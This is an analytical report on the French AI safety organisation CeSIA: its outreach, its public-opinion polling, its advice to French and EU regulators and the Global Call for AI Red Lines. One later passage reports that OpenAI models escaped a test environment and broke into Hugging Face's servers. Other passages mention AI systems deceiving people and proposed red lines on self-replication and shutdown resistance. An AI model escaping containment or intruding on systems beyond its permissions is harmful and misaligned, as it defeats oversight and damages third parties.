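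But the three million views came from fewer than three million people in France, because some people watch a video more than once and French-language videos also have viewers in Belgium, Switzerland, Quebec and much of Africa. If, for illustration, each viewer played the video 1.2 times on average and 80% of viewers lived in France, two million people there would have watched it, or about 6% of French YouTube users. Some of them would have stopped after a minute or two.

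The true share could be higher or lower than 6%, but it is very unlikely to be as high as CeSIA's figure, which would be right only if every view came from a different person in France. According to Ségerie's CV, the total has since risen to four million views, which by the same method would be almost 12% of users.

Even two million viewers would be a remarkable audience for a subject that EffiSciences had been explaining in lecture halls. CeSIA can claim only part of the credit, because a YouTuber with an audience that large chose the topic and made the video, and might have done so without help. CeSIA did not report what viewers thought afterwards. A poll could ask people whether they had seen a video about AI risk and compare the views of those who had with the views of those who had not.

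### What the French told OpinionWay

In spring 2026 CeSIA published *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* ("Only 8% of French people want to accelerate AI"), with the results of what it called its first detailed opinion poll, conducted by the French polling company OpinionWay.

| Opinion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Want to accelerate AI development in France and Europe | 8% |
| Want to slow it strongly or pause it temporarily | 42% |
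| Want AI "directed above all towards safety, rights and ethics" | 62% |
| Want it directed towards "performance and innovation" | 21% |
| Worry that AI could help design chemical or biological weapons | 78% |
| Fear loss of control over some AI systems | 75% |
| Support international agreements banning AI that threatens human life or basic rights | Nearly 80% |

CeSIA added that large majorities supported compulsory independent audits, stricter legal liability for AI providers and compulsory reporting of incidents.

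The newsletter includes no sample size, interview dates or full questionnaire, which pollsters usually publish. For example, Cluster17's *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), a poll for the magazine *Le Point*, reports that 2,242 adults answered online on 15 and 16 April 2023, with quotas for sex, age, occupation, region and type of town. Cluster17's *Le regard des Français sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), another poll for the magazine just before the Paris summit, reports that 1,543 people answered from 4 to 7 February.

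The wording probably matters more than the missing sample size. With 1,000 respondents, a common number for such polls, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between 8% and 42%.

The 8% and the 42% make up only half the respondents, and CeSIA does not report how the other half answered. Many may have wanted AI to continue at its present pace, or had no opinion. The headline is accurate, but it would be just as accurate, though much less striking, to say that most respondents did not ask for a pause or a strong slowdown.

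For the question behind the 62%, people were asked to choose between safety, rights and ethics on one side and performance and innovation on the other. Someone who worries about biased hiring software and someone who worries about losing control of AI would give the same answer, so the result doesn't measure how many people share CeSIA's particular concern. CeSIA's translation of "safety" as *sécurité* adds to the confusion, because in everyday French the word also covers crime and computer security. In CeSIA's own newsletter, the title of the international report on AI safety uses another word, *sûreté*.

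The questions about weapons and loss of control are more specific, but people can say they are worried about a danger they had not thought about until the interviewer raised it. Few people would oppose banning AI that threatens human life. A tougher question would include a drawback of the ban, such as French companies falling behind American ones.

CeSIA interpreted the results as a rebuke to recent policy from both left and right, though it did not publish figures by party. It wrote that the results gave France a "democratic mandate" to act on AI safety during its 2026 G7 presidency. In the job advertisement, it called the gap between citizens and institutions "underexploited". CeSIA meant the poll to help it persuade officials as well as to inform the public.

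### Other French polls

Polls that CeSIA did not fund also found the French wary of AI, though none asked quite the same questions. The French AI Commission had already cited an Ipsos survey in which 68% favoured a pause, compared with 42% in CeSIA's poll. The difference does not show that support has fallen, because CeSIA's respondents could choose between several speeds, which gave them more alternatives to a pause, while Ipsos asked only whether people approved of one.

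The closest match to the 8% is a figure about politics. In September 2026, ahead of the next presidential election, *Présidentielle 2027 les Français face à l'IA* (2026), from the think tank Le Laboratoire de la République, reported that only 5% of the French saw AI as an opportunity to improve democratic debate, while 40% saw mainly a risk to democracy and 38% saw both. These findings support CeSIA's claim that enthusiasts are a small minority. But they concern the danger to elections, and someone who fears fake videos of candidates could still want French AI companies to grow faster.

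Google and Euralia, whose interests differed from CeSIA's, commissioned a poll in May 2025. Even so, Gérard, Reich and Riedler (2025), in *Les enjeux du numérique et du développement de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, found that the French considered digital technology in general good for companies and society but had more mixed views of AI. People who did not use AI were especially critical of it.

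That finding matters because generative AI use has spread quickly. According to Ipsos BVA's *IA & Politique* (2026), more than two thirds of the French had tried a generative AI tool by January 2026. The telecoms regulator Arcep's *Baromètre du Numérique 2026* (2026) found that 51% of people aged 18 to 24 used one every day, compared with only 17% of those over 60. The Laboratoire de la République found that 47% of people aged 65 or over saw AI mainly as a threat to democracy, compared with 30% of those aged 18 to 24.

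Young people may worry less about AI because they use it more, or simply because they are young. If familiarity is the reason, support for slowing AI down could shrink as more people use it. A serious accident could have the opposite effect. CeSIA would need to repeat its poll with the same questions to learn which way opinion is moving.

### Objections in France

Some French objections concern the whole effort to warn the public about extreme risks, and others the organisations behind it.

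#### From AI ethics

People in AI ethics often object that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. In its 2024 request, CeSIA wrote that AI ethics and AI safety were "somewhat divided", that early signs of this were appearing in France, and that its own project might polarise the debate. It planned to invite experts with different beliefs to the same round tables.

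CeSIA held a series of discussions called the Turing Dialogues. The participants included the data protection authority (CNIL), the software organisation Mozilla and the French company Mistral, so CeSIA was not talking only to people who agreed with it.

CeSIA has also given more attention to present harms than its name might suggest. Ségerie spoke to *Techniques de l'Ingénieur* about sexual deepfakes in South Korea and about the private emails that people paste into ChatGPT. In the newsletter on the poll, CeSIA criticised the EU for delays in protecting people from scams and harm to children's mental health. This partly answers the objection, since audits and liability would help with both kinds of harm, but it does not settle how to divide money and researchers when there is not enough for both.

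In a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), Pajot (2024) was sceptical of the stories on all sides, including human extinction, limitless science, the race for power and the fear of being left behind, and warned that they could create unrealistic expectations. The warning applies to CeSIA's "new narratives" as much as to the president's speeches about acceleration, though a story can be true even if it is useful to the person telling it.

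#### From industry

The clearest recent example of an industry objection was about another organisation, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In July 2026, AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reported that Mistral had come ninth and last in the institute's ranking of how companies managed the risks of their AI, which was based on assessments by seven experts.

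Mistral replied that the method suited companies that keep their models closed. Many of its own models are open for anyone to download and modify, so customers can add the safety controls they need. This objection has some merit, because the developer of an open model cannot supervise every use of it. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also publish many open models, and all three ranked above Mistral. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that Mistral, unlike most of the companies, had not answered the questionnaire.

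CeSIA disagrees with Mistral about open models for the same reason. A customer can add safety controls to a downloaded model, but someone who wants to misuse it can remove them. This matters most for the dangerous future models that CeSIA worries about.

#### From critics of effective altruism

Effective altruism got a great deal of bad press after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. This made it easy to attack a French organisation with roots in the movement by claiming that a wealthy foreign network was paying for its opinions.

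CeSIA did not mention effective altruism in its launch announcement, but it named its main funders, and anyone who looked them up would soon find the connection. Naming its funders was a better defence than silence, and publishing the amounts would make that defence stronger, since readers could then see how much CeSIA depended on any one donor.

The source of CeSIA's money is a reason to check the claims that help it raise more, including the size of its YouTube audience and the wording of its poll, but does not show whether the arguments are right.

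## Advice to French and European officials, 2024 to 2026

In mid-2024 CeSIA was still looking for someone to lead its policy work. When it introduced itself publicly at the end of that year, it said it was in frequent contact with regulators, had helped draft European rules and had advised the government on a national institute for testing AI. Officials rarely record whose advice they follow, so the best way to judge CeSIA's influence is to compare what it wanted with what governments did, and to ask what else could explain their decisions.

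### The Turing Dialogues

CeSIA got to know many of these officials through its round tables, the Turing Dialogues. The participants it named included the data protection authority CNIL, Mozilla, Mistral, and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. They also included the OECD, whose mostly rich member countries compare policies and agree on common principles, and two French state bodies that would later help run the national institute. These were ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, and LNE, a laboratory that tests products and checks measuring instruments.

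CeSIA listed the organisations but not the people they sent, so the list does not show how senior those people were.

Before the Paris summit of February 2025, CeSIA ran a series of these round tables on governance, which the organisers accepted as an official side event. One session, announced in CeSIA's *ROUNDTABLE* as an online meeting, was about whether countries could agree on how to evaluate AI systems. For example, two national institutes might test whether a model can break into a computer network. If one gives it a single attempt and no tools, while the other gives it a hundred attempts and the software real hackers use, they may reach opposite conclusions, and the model's developer will naturally quote the more reassuring one.

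The first three speakers announced were Campos of SaferAI, Miailhe of PRISM Eval and Agnès Delaborde, who ran a department at LNE; more were to follow. The session gave a public laboratory a chance to hear people who test advanced models, but the three speakers were unlikely to disagree about whether such tests were needed.

CeSIA did not publish conclusions from the series, but it reported that it had presented AI risks at the headquarters of many of the participating organisations and had formed "close links" with LNE. It also shared information with the OECD on quantitative risk thresholds, which are numerical limits on how likely a given kind of harm may be. CeSIA later gave its newsletter readers an example from European aviation rules, which require a fault that could bring down a large aircraft to have a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can estimate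 this probability from long experience of part failures. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems helping people to build weapons, so any number there would depend heavily on expert judgement.

CeSIA also joined a project of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, to list the risks of AI and possible solutions to each. It wrote about the world's AI safety institutes for the OECD's policy website. Ségerie calls himself an "OECD AI Expert" in his CV, while the OECD's page *Charbel-Raphael Segerie* lists him as an "observer" in its AI network. The OECD may use both terms for members of the same network.

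### The Paris summit

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in February 2025, the third in a series that began in Britain in 2023. CeSIA sent a submission to the organisers' consultation of experts and counted 11 citations of it in the final report.

That is a good result for an organisation less than a year old, and it suggests that the submission was useful. But a citation can mean anything from adopting a proposal to mentioning it among several others, and CeSIA didn't list the 11 passages. The report also only advised the organisers, who still had to negotiate a text with dozens of governments.

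CeSIA also co-organised a symposium on AI safety with talks by Bengio, Russell and Dan Nechita, who had worked on the EU AI Act negotiations at the European Parliament. Ségerie lists it under the summit in his CV, although CeSIA had described it at the end of 2024. According to CeSIA, everyone on the panel was interested in "red lines" to manage the risks of AI. Ségerie says CeSIA also hosted an official side event with GovAI, the United Nations and METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own.

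The summit's closing declaration included none of this. The signatories praised the earlier summits for their work on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They called for AI to be safe, secure, trustworthy, open, inclusive and ethical, and promised to keep working on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information. They set no red lines or risk thresholds and did not require anyone to test a model. About 60 countries signed, but not the United States or Britain. The British government complained that the text did too little about national security.

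The French government had a different purpose for the summit. At a later Assemblée nationale hearing, a speaker recalled that the president had announced €109 billion of private investment in France and that the European Commission had promised to mobilise €200 billion. Macron told the summit that France and Europe would "accelerate". CeSIA wrote in 2026 that the summit had made no significant progress on international coordination about risks, a judgement that also fairly describes its own efforts there. A small non-profit could probably have done little to change the result, since the American government would not sign even this text.

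### The national institute

Just before the summit, the French government created INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), it created no new legal structure but brought together four existing bodies: ANSSI, LNE, the research institute Inria and PEReN, a state team of experts who help regulators examine digital platforms.

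The government gave two main reasons. People would need to trust AI before France could use it widely in sensitive fields such as medicine and education, and France wanted a full role in the international network of AI safety institutes. It also cited the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, in which it and other governments had agreed to promote safe AI.

#### Did CeSIA shape it?

CeSIA wrote in late 2024 that it was advising the government on the institute. Institut Montaigne and the government's AI commission had already called for France to evaluate advanced systems. The commission did so in March 2024, the month CeSIA gives as its start date.

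CeSIA also expected a different arrangement, writing that LNE was "going to set up" the French organisation. LNE instead became one of four members. The economy ministry's directorate for business and the general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, run the institute together. CeSIA may have relied on what its contacts at LNE hoped for, or the government may have changed its mind.

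People close to CeSIA could also have had some influence indirectly, through Institut Montaigne, where Rignell of CeSIA's board and Tom David of EffiSciences had both worked. If the institute helped to persuade the government, some of the credit belongs to them, though not to CeSIA's advice in 2024.

The French government did not mention CeSIA in its official reasons for creating INESIA. This is weak evidence against CeSIA's influence, because governments seldom acknowledge the organisations that lobby them. The content of INESIA's work is a better test.

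#### The plan for 2026 and 2027

The institute first published a work plan about a year after its creation. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* describes 11 projects in three areas, with some work common to all of them.

| Area | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Support for regulators | Evaluation tools for the national authorities that enforce the AI Act; quarterly briefings on the law; a shared library for testing programs that detect AI-generated content; methods for testing the security of AI products |
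| Systemic risks | Independent evidence on the gravest risks; evaluation of AI agents; a stronger place for France in the network of safety institutes |
| Performance and reliability | Open competitions on particular evaluation tasks |
| Common work | Following new research, annual scientific meetings, and shared software and hardware for tests |

The area closest to CeSIA's concerns is systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. LeMagIT explained that for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, outsiders usually have to accept the developers' own assessments. The members of INESIA want to provide a counterweight, and plan to identify the most relevant research, compare ways of reducing each risk and build sets of test questions. They will do the same for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with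 little supervision.

CeSIA had argued for independent evaluation of this kind, and its BELLS project tests filters, which are one way to reduce risk. But any institute with this mission would probably do the same work. The AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risks, so the French authorities have to understand those risks whatever CeSIA advises.

The most detailed project, on the security of AI products, has a clearer origin, since it extends ANSSI's usual security work to AI. The agency has led this work since 2025 and is collecting known attacks and defences so that outside laboratories can eventually carry out the tests. It also organised an exercise for the Paris summit that simulated a cyber crisis involving AI. Drawing on that exercise, ANSSI (2025) recommended that organisations treat AI as part of the cybersecurity they already manage, protect the core of their AI systems,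 and include AI in their plans for recovering from attacks.

LeMagIT's account of the plan does not mention CeSIA. It also does not describe a project devoted to loss of control, the concern that most distinguishes CeSIA from an ordinary cybersecurity organisation, although the work on agents could include it. CeSIA's contacts may have helped some officials understand the subject sooner, but the available evidence does not show that those contacts changed the institute.

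The plan also has weaknesses. LeMagIT noted that the most important results had no public deadlines, and its coverage gave no budget. Because INESIA is not a separate legal body, it depends on what its four members are willing to contribute.

### The Code of Practice

The EU AI Act sets out the duties of general-purpose AI providers in broad terms, and the Code of Practice turns them into specific steps. For the most capable models, a company promises to decide in advance how it will assess severe risks, test the model, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code with many interested parties, and signing is voluntary. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025 and, with the member states' AI Board, confirmed that it was an adequate way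 to show compliance.

Small organisations had an unusually good opportunity to influence the Code, because they could comment on successive drafts. Ségerie writes in his CV that CeSIA contributed to all three rounds, with recommendations "included verbatim in the final draft". There is little doubt that CeSIA took part, since it described the work during the drafting. The claim of verbatim inclusion is harder to assess, because Ségerie does not say which recommendations he means or where they appear in the Code.

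To show that its advice led to a change, CeSIA would have to publish its submissions and mark the matching passages, so that readers could check whether the words were missing from the previous draft. Even an exact match would not be conclusive, because hundreds of participants commented on the same drafts and several may have proposed the same change. AI safety organisations often share draft comments with each other.

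The Code only partly matches what CeSIA is known to want. In its newsletter a year later, CeSIA complained that AI models, unlike pressure cookers and bags of cement, faced no compulsory independent evaluation in Europe, and that developers measured themselves against risk thresholds they had set. The Code does ask signatories to bring in outside evaluators for the most capable models, but it allows exceptions and no company has to sign it. CeSIA clearly did not get its way on the thresholds, which the Code leaves developers to set.

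Others who wanted strict rules were also disappointed. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported that a group of members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute removals of public transparency measures and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. One of them, Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, said that providers had obtained "important concessions" and now had no excuse for not following the Code. So CeSIA may well have contributed some sentences to the Code, but it could not control the Code's overall direction.

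### Evaluating manipulation for the AI Office

CeSIA's most concrete role in European policy comes from a contract to help the AI Office check whether companies were following the law. The office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* gave the tender's total value as €9,080,000, divided into six lots. Five covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way AI interacts with society. The sixth was for software to test agents.

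According to Ségerie, CeSIA is part of the consortium on harmful manipulation from 2026 to 2028, along with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp. Apart Research had earlier run the hackathons that EffiSciences hosted. Ségerie wrote that CeSIA would focus on risk modelling, but he did not give its share of the funding.

#### What an evaluator does

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists similar tasks for all five risks. The contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen. They then write scenarios, set thresholds, build new tests that only the Commission can see, adapt public tests, and draw up a standard procedure and report form. The Office can also ask for special studies, and the contractors brief it regularly on new models, incidents and ways of reducing risk.

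Risk modelling comes before the tests because it determines what they should measure. For example, the operator of a chatbot that millions of lonely people use as a companion might instruct it to turn users against a political candidate. To cause serious harm, the chatbot would have to gain users' trust, steer conversations towards the election without making them suspicious, and change their beliefs for long enough to affect their votes. A risk model estimates how likely each step is and how many people it would affect. Testers then know that they have to check whether the chatbot's influence grows over weeks of conversation and lasts afterwards, as well as whether it can write a persuasive leaflet.

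The special studies in the notice include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. To study manipulation, for example, researchers might ask two groups to persuade strangers of something false and give only one group an AI system. If both groups do equally well, the system has added little, even if its messages look alarming.

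Keeping some tests private stops developers from training a model on the questions, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the work and judge how well CeSIA does it.

Ségerie calls himself an "official evaluator" in his CV, but the AI Office holds the legal powers. The AI Act lets it monitor providers and evaluate their models, and the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk or restrict access to a model. The contractors provide evidence and technical help. A threshold that CeSIA helps write could still matter a great deal if the Commission uses it to decide when to act.

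The subject is slightly surprising, because the dangers that Ségerie had stressed in public, such as autonomous cyberattacks, fall under other lots. SecureBio (2026) announced that SaferAI, Campos's organisation, belonged to the consortium for one of these, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, leads that consortium, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Two organisations with roots in EffiSciences therefore advise the AI Office on severe risks. Their places depend on competitive bids, which makes them better evidence of expertise than meetings or citations.

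The contract also gives CeSIA a financial interest in how the AI Act is enforced, because the Office will need more contractors if it examines more models. CeSIA held the same views before it had the contract, so the contract is no reason to think that money changed them, but CeSIA should mention it whenever it campaigns on enforcement.

### Opposing the delays

CeSIA has not noticeably softened its criticism of the Commission. In late 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a law to simplify EU digital rules. It would delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that police forces and courts use, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products to August 2028. Providers that decided their own systems were not high-risk would also not have to record that decision in the EU's public database.

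The dispute was partly about technical standards. Companies need these standards to know in practice what the law requires, and the standards were late. The industry association Digital Europe argued that companies could not comply "without the missing pieces". CeSIA replied that Article 41 of the AI Act already allowed the Commission to write its own provisional specifications. This would have been a reasonable alternative if the Commission had begun early. By late 2025, with less than a year left and no specifications written, companies would have had little time to adapt.

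The Omnibus is the clearest case of CeSIA publicly opposing a specific measure. France supported it, so CeSIA was opposing its own government as well as the Commission. Despite CeSIA's opposition, the law entered into force in July 2026 with the same two dates the Commission had proposed, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The delay did not apply to the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. From 2 August 2026 it could demand documents, have models evaluated, order corrections and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. On 9 July CeSIA and six other European organisations sent the Commission's president an open letter, also signed by Bengio, Russell and Benifei, asking her to use these powers diligently. The powers had been in the law since 2024, so the letter could affect only how often the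 Commission uses them, and against whom.

### France's position by late 2026

The French government still wanted to accelerate AI in 2026, but it talked about the dangers more than it had at the Paris summit. France held the G7 presidency, and one of its announced digital priorities was to "work towards establishing an international consensus on AI safety". CeSIA saw the ministerial meeting in Paris on 29 May as an opportunity.

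The ministers increasingly treated AI as a matter of national security. On 19 June the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest. According to the Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), France must fully control and protect the technology from its design onwards and be ready by 2030 for a possible major conflict. The policy was to build more military AI under French control, and it had little to do with the limits CeSIA wanted.

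In September France held the monthly presidency of the UN Security Council under its ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont (United Nations, 2026). On 23 September the council's 15 members heard from the heads of leading AI laboratories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to Clubic, the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned that the most advanced models were showing abilities "that had not been anticipated". The government's AI commission had taken a more reassuring tone in 2024.

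In October Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI. At these meetings the president, senior ministers and military leaders decide on matters such as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and major crises. The Élysée called AI a strategic field with major consequences for national security and sovereignty, comparable to space and nuclear technology. The participants were to examine the risks to public administration and companies and to set French and European priorities. The Élysée's statement did not include the council's decisions.

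#### CeSIA or events?

Ségerie has spoken twice about AI risks at the Palais du Luxembourg, the seat of the Sénat, once in front of the AI minister. Outside groups can hold conferences there with a senator's support, so the Sénat did not necessarily ask for his advice. Through these talks, the round tables and the press coverage, CeSIA probably made the risks more familiar to some French officials. The G7 priority is close to what it had been asking for.

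The events of 2026 explain the change in tone much better. In the spring, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company with French founders and offices in Paris. These were concrete security problems, and governments that had never heard of CeSIA were responding to them. CeSIA noted that even the American administration, which had been hostile to regulation, was considering government approval for new models.

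The timing also suggests that CeSIA's warnings were not decisive. CeSIA advised the government throughout the preparations for the Paris summit but saw little result there, and the French position became more cautious only after the new models and the break-in. The contacts may still have mattered in a smaller way, because a minister who already understands an argument can respond faster when an incident confirms it.

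The form of the response also suggests a different influence. The SGDSN prepares the defence councils, supervises ANSSI and jointly runs INESIA, so the state's security experts have much more direct access to the president than a non-profit does. They tend to ask how France can protect itself from other people's AI and avoid depending on it. CeSIA also asks what no one, including a French company, should be allowed to build. The government's decisions in 2026 did not go that far.

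France was slow to adopt even ordinary cybersecurity rules. Its bill to apply the EU's NIS2 directive would place duties on about 15,000 organisations in 18 sectors, including reporting incidents within 24 hours. Deputies extended the bill in committee to software publishers, which could include companies that develop AI tools. France missed the directive's October 2024 deadline, and the Commission took France to the EU's Court of Justice in July 2026. The Assemblée nationale was due to debate the bill on 7 October 2026, but took it off the agenda the day before.

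## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the dispute over its wording

The Paris summit of February 2025 ended without any agreement on red lines, the uses or behaviours of AI that governments would prohibit under all circumstances. CeSIA then spent about seven months preparing a public appeal for red lines, though some of the team had expected to finish within ten days of the summit. Ségerie later wrote on LessWrong that his own estimate had been more realistic than his colleagues' but still wrong by a factor of ten.

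CeSIA's two main partners were The Future Society, the think tank that Miailhe co-founded, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Ségerie led the work with Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, and 20 other organisations joined as partners.

Calls for AI red lines predated the 2025 campaign. CeSIA had argued for them in its 2024 op-ed, and scientists including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao had called for them at a meeting in Beijing that March, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the scientists wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. The 2025 organisers also wanted support from people outside computer science, whom governments might find harder to ignore.

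Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call on 22 September 2025 at the United Nations' 80th anniversary meeting in New York. The organisers planned to present it at UN headquarters three days later, during AI Safety Connect. According to Communications of the ACM, Miailhe had also co-founded that event series.

### The demand

In the first two of the text's four paragraphs, the signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen dangers including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children and mass unemployment. They add that some systems have already deceived people, and that many experts expect meaningful human control to become harder in the coming years.

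The signatories urge governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, and to ensure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They want the lines to be clear and verifiable, and to build on existing rules and promises companies have already made.

Those promises date mainly from the 2024 Seoul summit, where companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless sufficiently reduced. In his LessWrong launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Ségerie wrote that nothing prevented a company from setting its thresholds too high or setting none, so the coordination problem that CeSIA had described at its own launch remained.

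The organisers also published an FAQ that describes three levels of enforcement. A treaty would harmonise the rules, national authorities would license and audit advanced systems, and an international body would check compliance. Their model for that body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

The signatories asked for an agreement on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers' own plan for that date was less ambitious and would only start the process. They hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments to begin negotiating a treaty.

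### The signatories

More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to its launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, among them Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Enrico Letta of Italy. Three senior people from AI companies also signed: Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security.

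According to the campaign's website, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines by mid-2026. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several prominent Chinese academics. The totals are the organisers' own count, but they check submissions before publishing names, so outsiders can also check many of the signatures.

The website advertises 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. This count is slightly generous because it includes three people listed as Nobel recipients through an organisation: a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate and two scientists from the UN's climate panel. Of the other 12, nine won a Nobel Prize themselves and three won the Turing Award but no Nobel Prize.

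The number of organisations is a weaker measure of support. The list includes research bodies such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but also a digital marketing agency and several groups close to CeSIA, including ML4Good, Apart Research and Safe AI Lausanne.

### What the organisers left out

The text names no red lines. In his LessWrong thread, *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, Ségerie explained that the exact wording was difficult and had to be negotiated. Even the core team was unsure about it, and he thought some of the proposed wordings would have done more harm than good. He wrote that adding a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project".

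The Global Call for AI Red Lines also does not mention extinction, although Hinton, Bengio and other signatories had signed the 2023 statement that ranked it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When a reader of the launch post expressed disappointment, Ségerie replied that the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The organisers wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which they considered the step before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early conversations with signatories suggested that policymakers found this wording more concrete.

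Another reader asked why the examples did not include superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people as far as people surpass animals. Ségerie answered that a ban on systems that improve themselves would stop the precursors to superintelligence. The reader pointed out that companies already use AI to write code and evaluate models, so having a person approve every step without much thought might satisfy such a ban while barely slowing development. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) identifies the same gap in the scientists' earlier red line on self-improvement, which leaves the criteria for meaningful human approval unclear.

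The last big question for the organisers was whether the text should demand an "IAEA for AI". They decided against it mainly because the phrase sounded too technical to non-specialists. Ségerie said CeSIA would push for such an agency in the next phase.

The wording about control seems to have been the better of the two main compromises. A former president can oppose losing control of AI without having a view on extinction, and the statement still describes a specific danger. The other compromise, leaving out the red lines themselves, removed the substance of what governments were supposed to agree on, and the organisers had to rely on the FAQ to supply it.

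### The examples in the FAQ

The organisers divided their examples of red lines into uses (what people do with AI) and behaviours (what the systems can do). The launch post lists eight examples, and by mid-2026 the organisers had added two more, on children and on persuasion.

| Kind | Example | What governments would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear command | Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons or take critical command decisions |
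| Use | Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
| Use | Mass surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance with AI |
| Use | Impersonation | Systems that make people believe they are dealing with a human |
| Use (added later) | Children's safety | AI-generated sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors |
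| Use (added later) | Persuasion | Systems more persuasive than human experts, used to manipulate large populations |
| Behaviour | Cyberattacks | The uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people develop them |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
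| Behaviour | Termination | Systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them |

The organisers cited existing agreements for several of their example red lines. The United States and China, for instance, have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. But the organisers wrote that they were not endorsing any specific line, and that scientists and diplomats would have to define the lines.

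A companion article on the OECD's policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, draws a slightly different distinction. Its lines on use restrict the people who deploy a system, while its lines on behaviour require developers to build the system so that it never does certain things, even when a user asks. A system that could copy itself to other computers but has never done so would not cross the line under this definition, provided its developers can show it never will. It would cross the line under the FAQ's definition, which prohibits systems *able* to copy themselves without authorisation.

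One commenter on the launch post objected that the lines on replication and termination could cover harmless software, such as evolutionary algorithms, which solve problems by copying and varying candidate solutions. Another cited a paper whose title claims that advanced AI systems have already surpassed the self-replication line. The reply was that the paper showed replication could work in principle, but that systems could not yet do it at full scale on the internet. The FAQ did not include the definition needed to decide whether anyone had crossed the line.

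### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who heads the team that runs LessWrong, made the most detailed criticism in late September 2025. He said he was glad overall about the project, but "none of these lines seem very red to me". He understood a red line as a clear threshold that triggers drastic action when someone crosses it.

He found no such trigger in the examples. People already used AI for mass surveillance and to impersonate humans. Models already gave slight help with biological weapons, so they had arguably crossed the line on weapons of mass destruction. Scores on replication tests kept rising, with no obvious point at which a regulator should step in.

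Habryka then invented three red lines, under which governments would prohibit AI that threatened the jobs of a substantial share of the population, communicated inaccurate information, or took water from communities with shortages. He thought all three were terrible policies and assumed that Ségerie did too, but he couldn't find any difference in form between them and the FAQ's examples. If almost any rule about AI could be a red line, he reasoned, the signatories had asked only for good regulation, which nearly everyone supports.

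His more serious charge was that the organisers wanted a fairly narrow set of policies but had gathered support for a vague phrase. He called this "quite sneaky" and expected conflict later, when signatories discovered they had agreed to very different things. By the end of the exchange he was much less confident that the project had been good.

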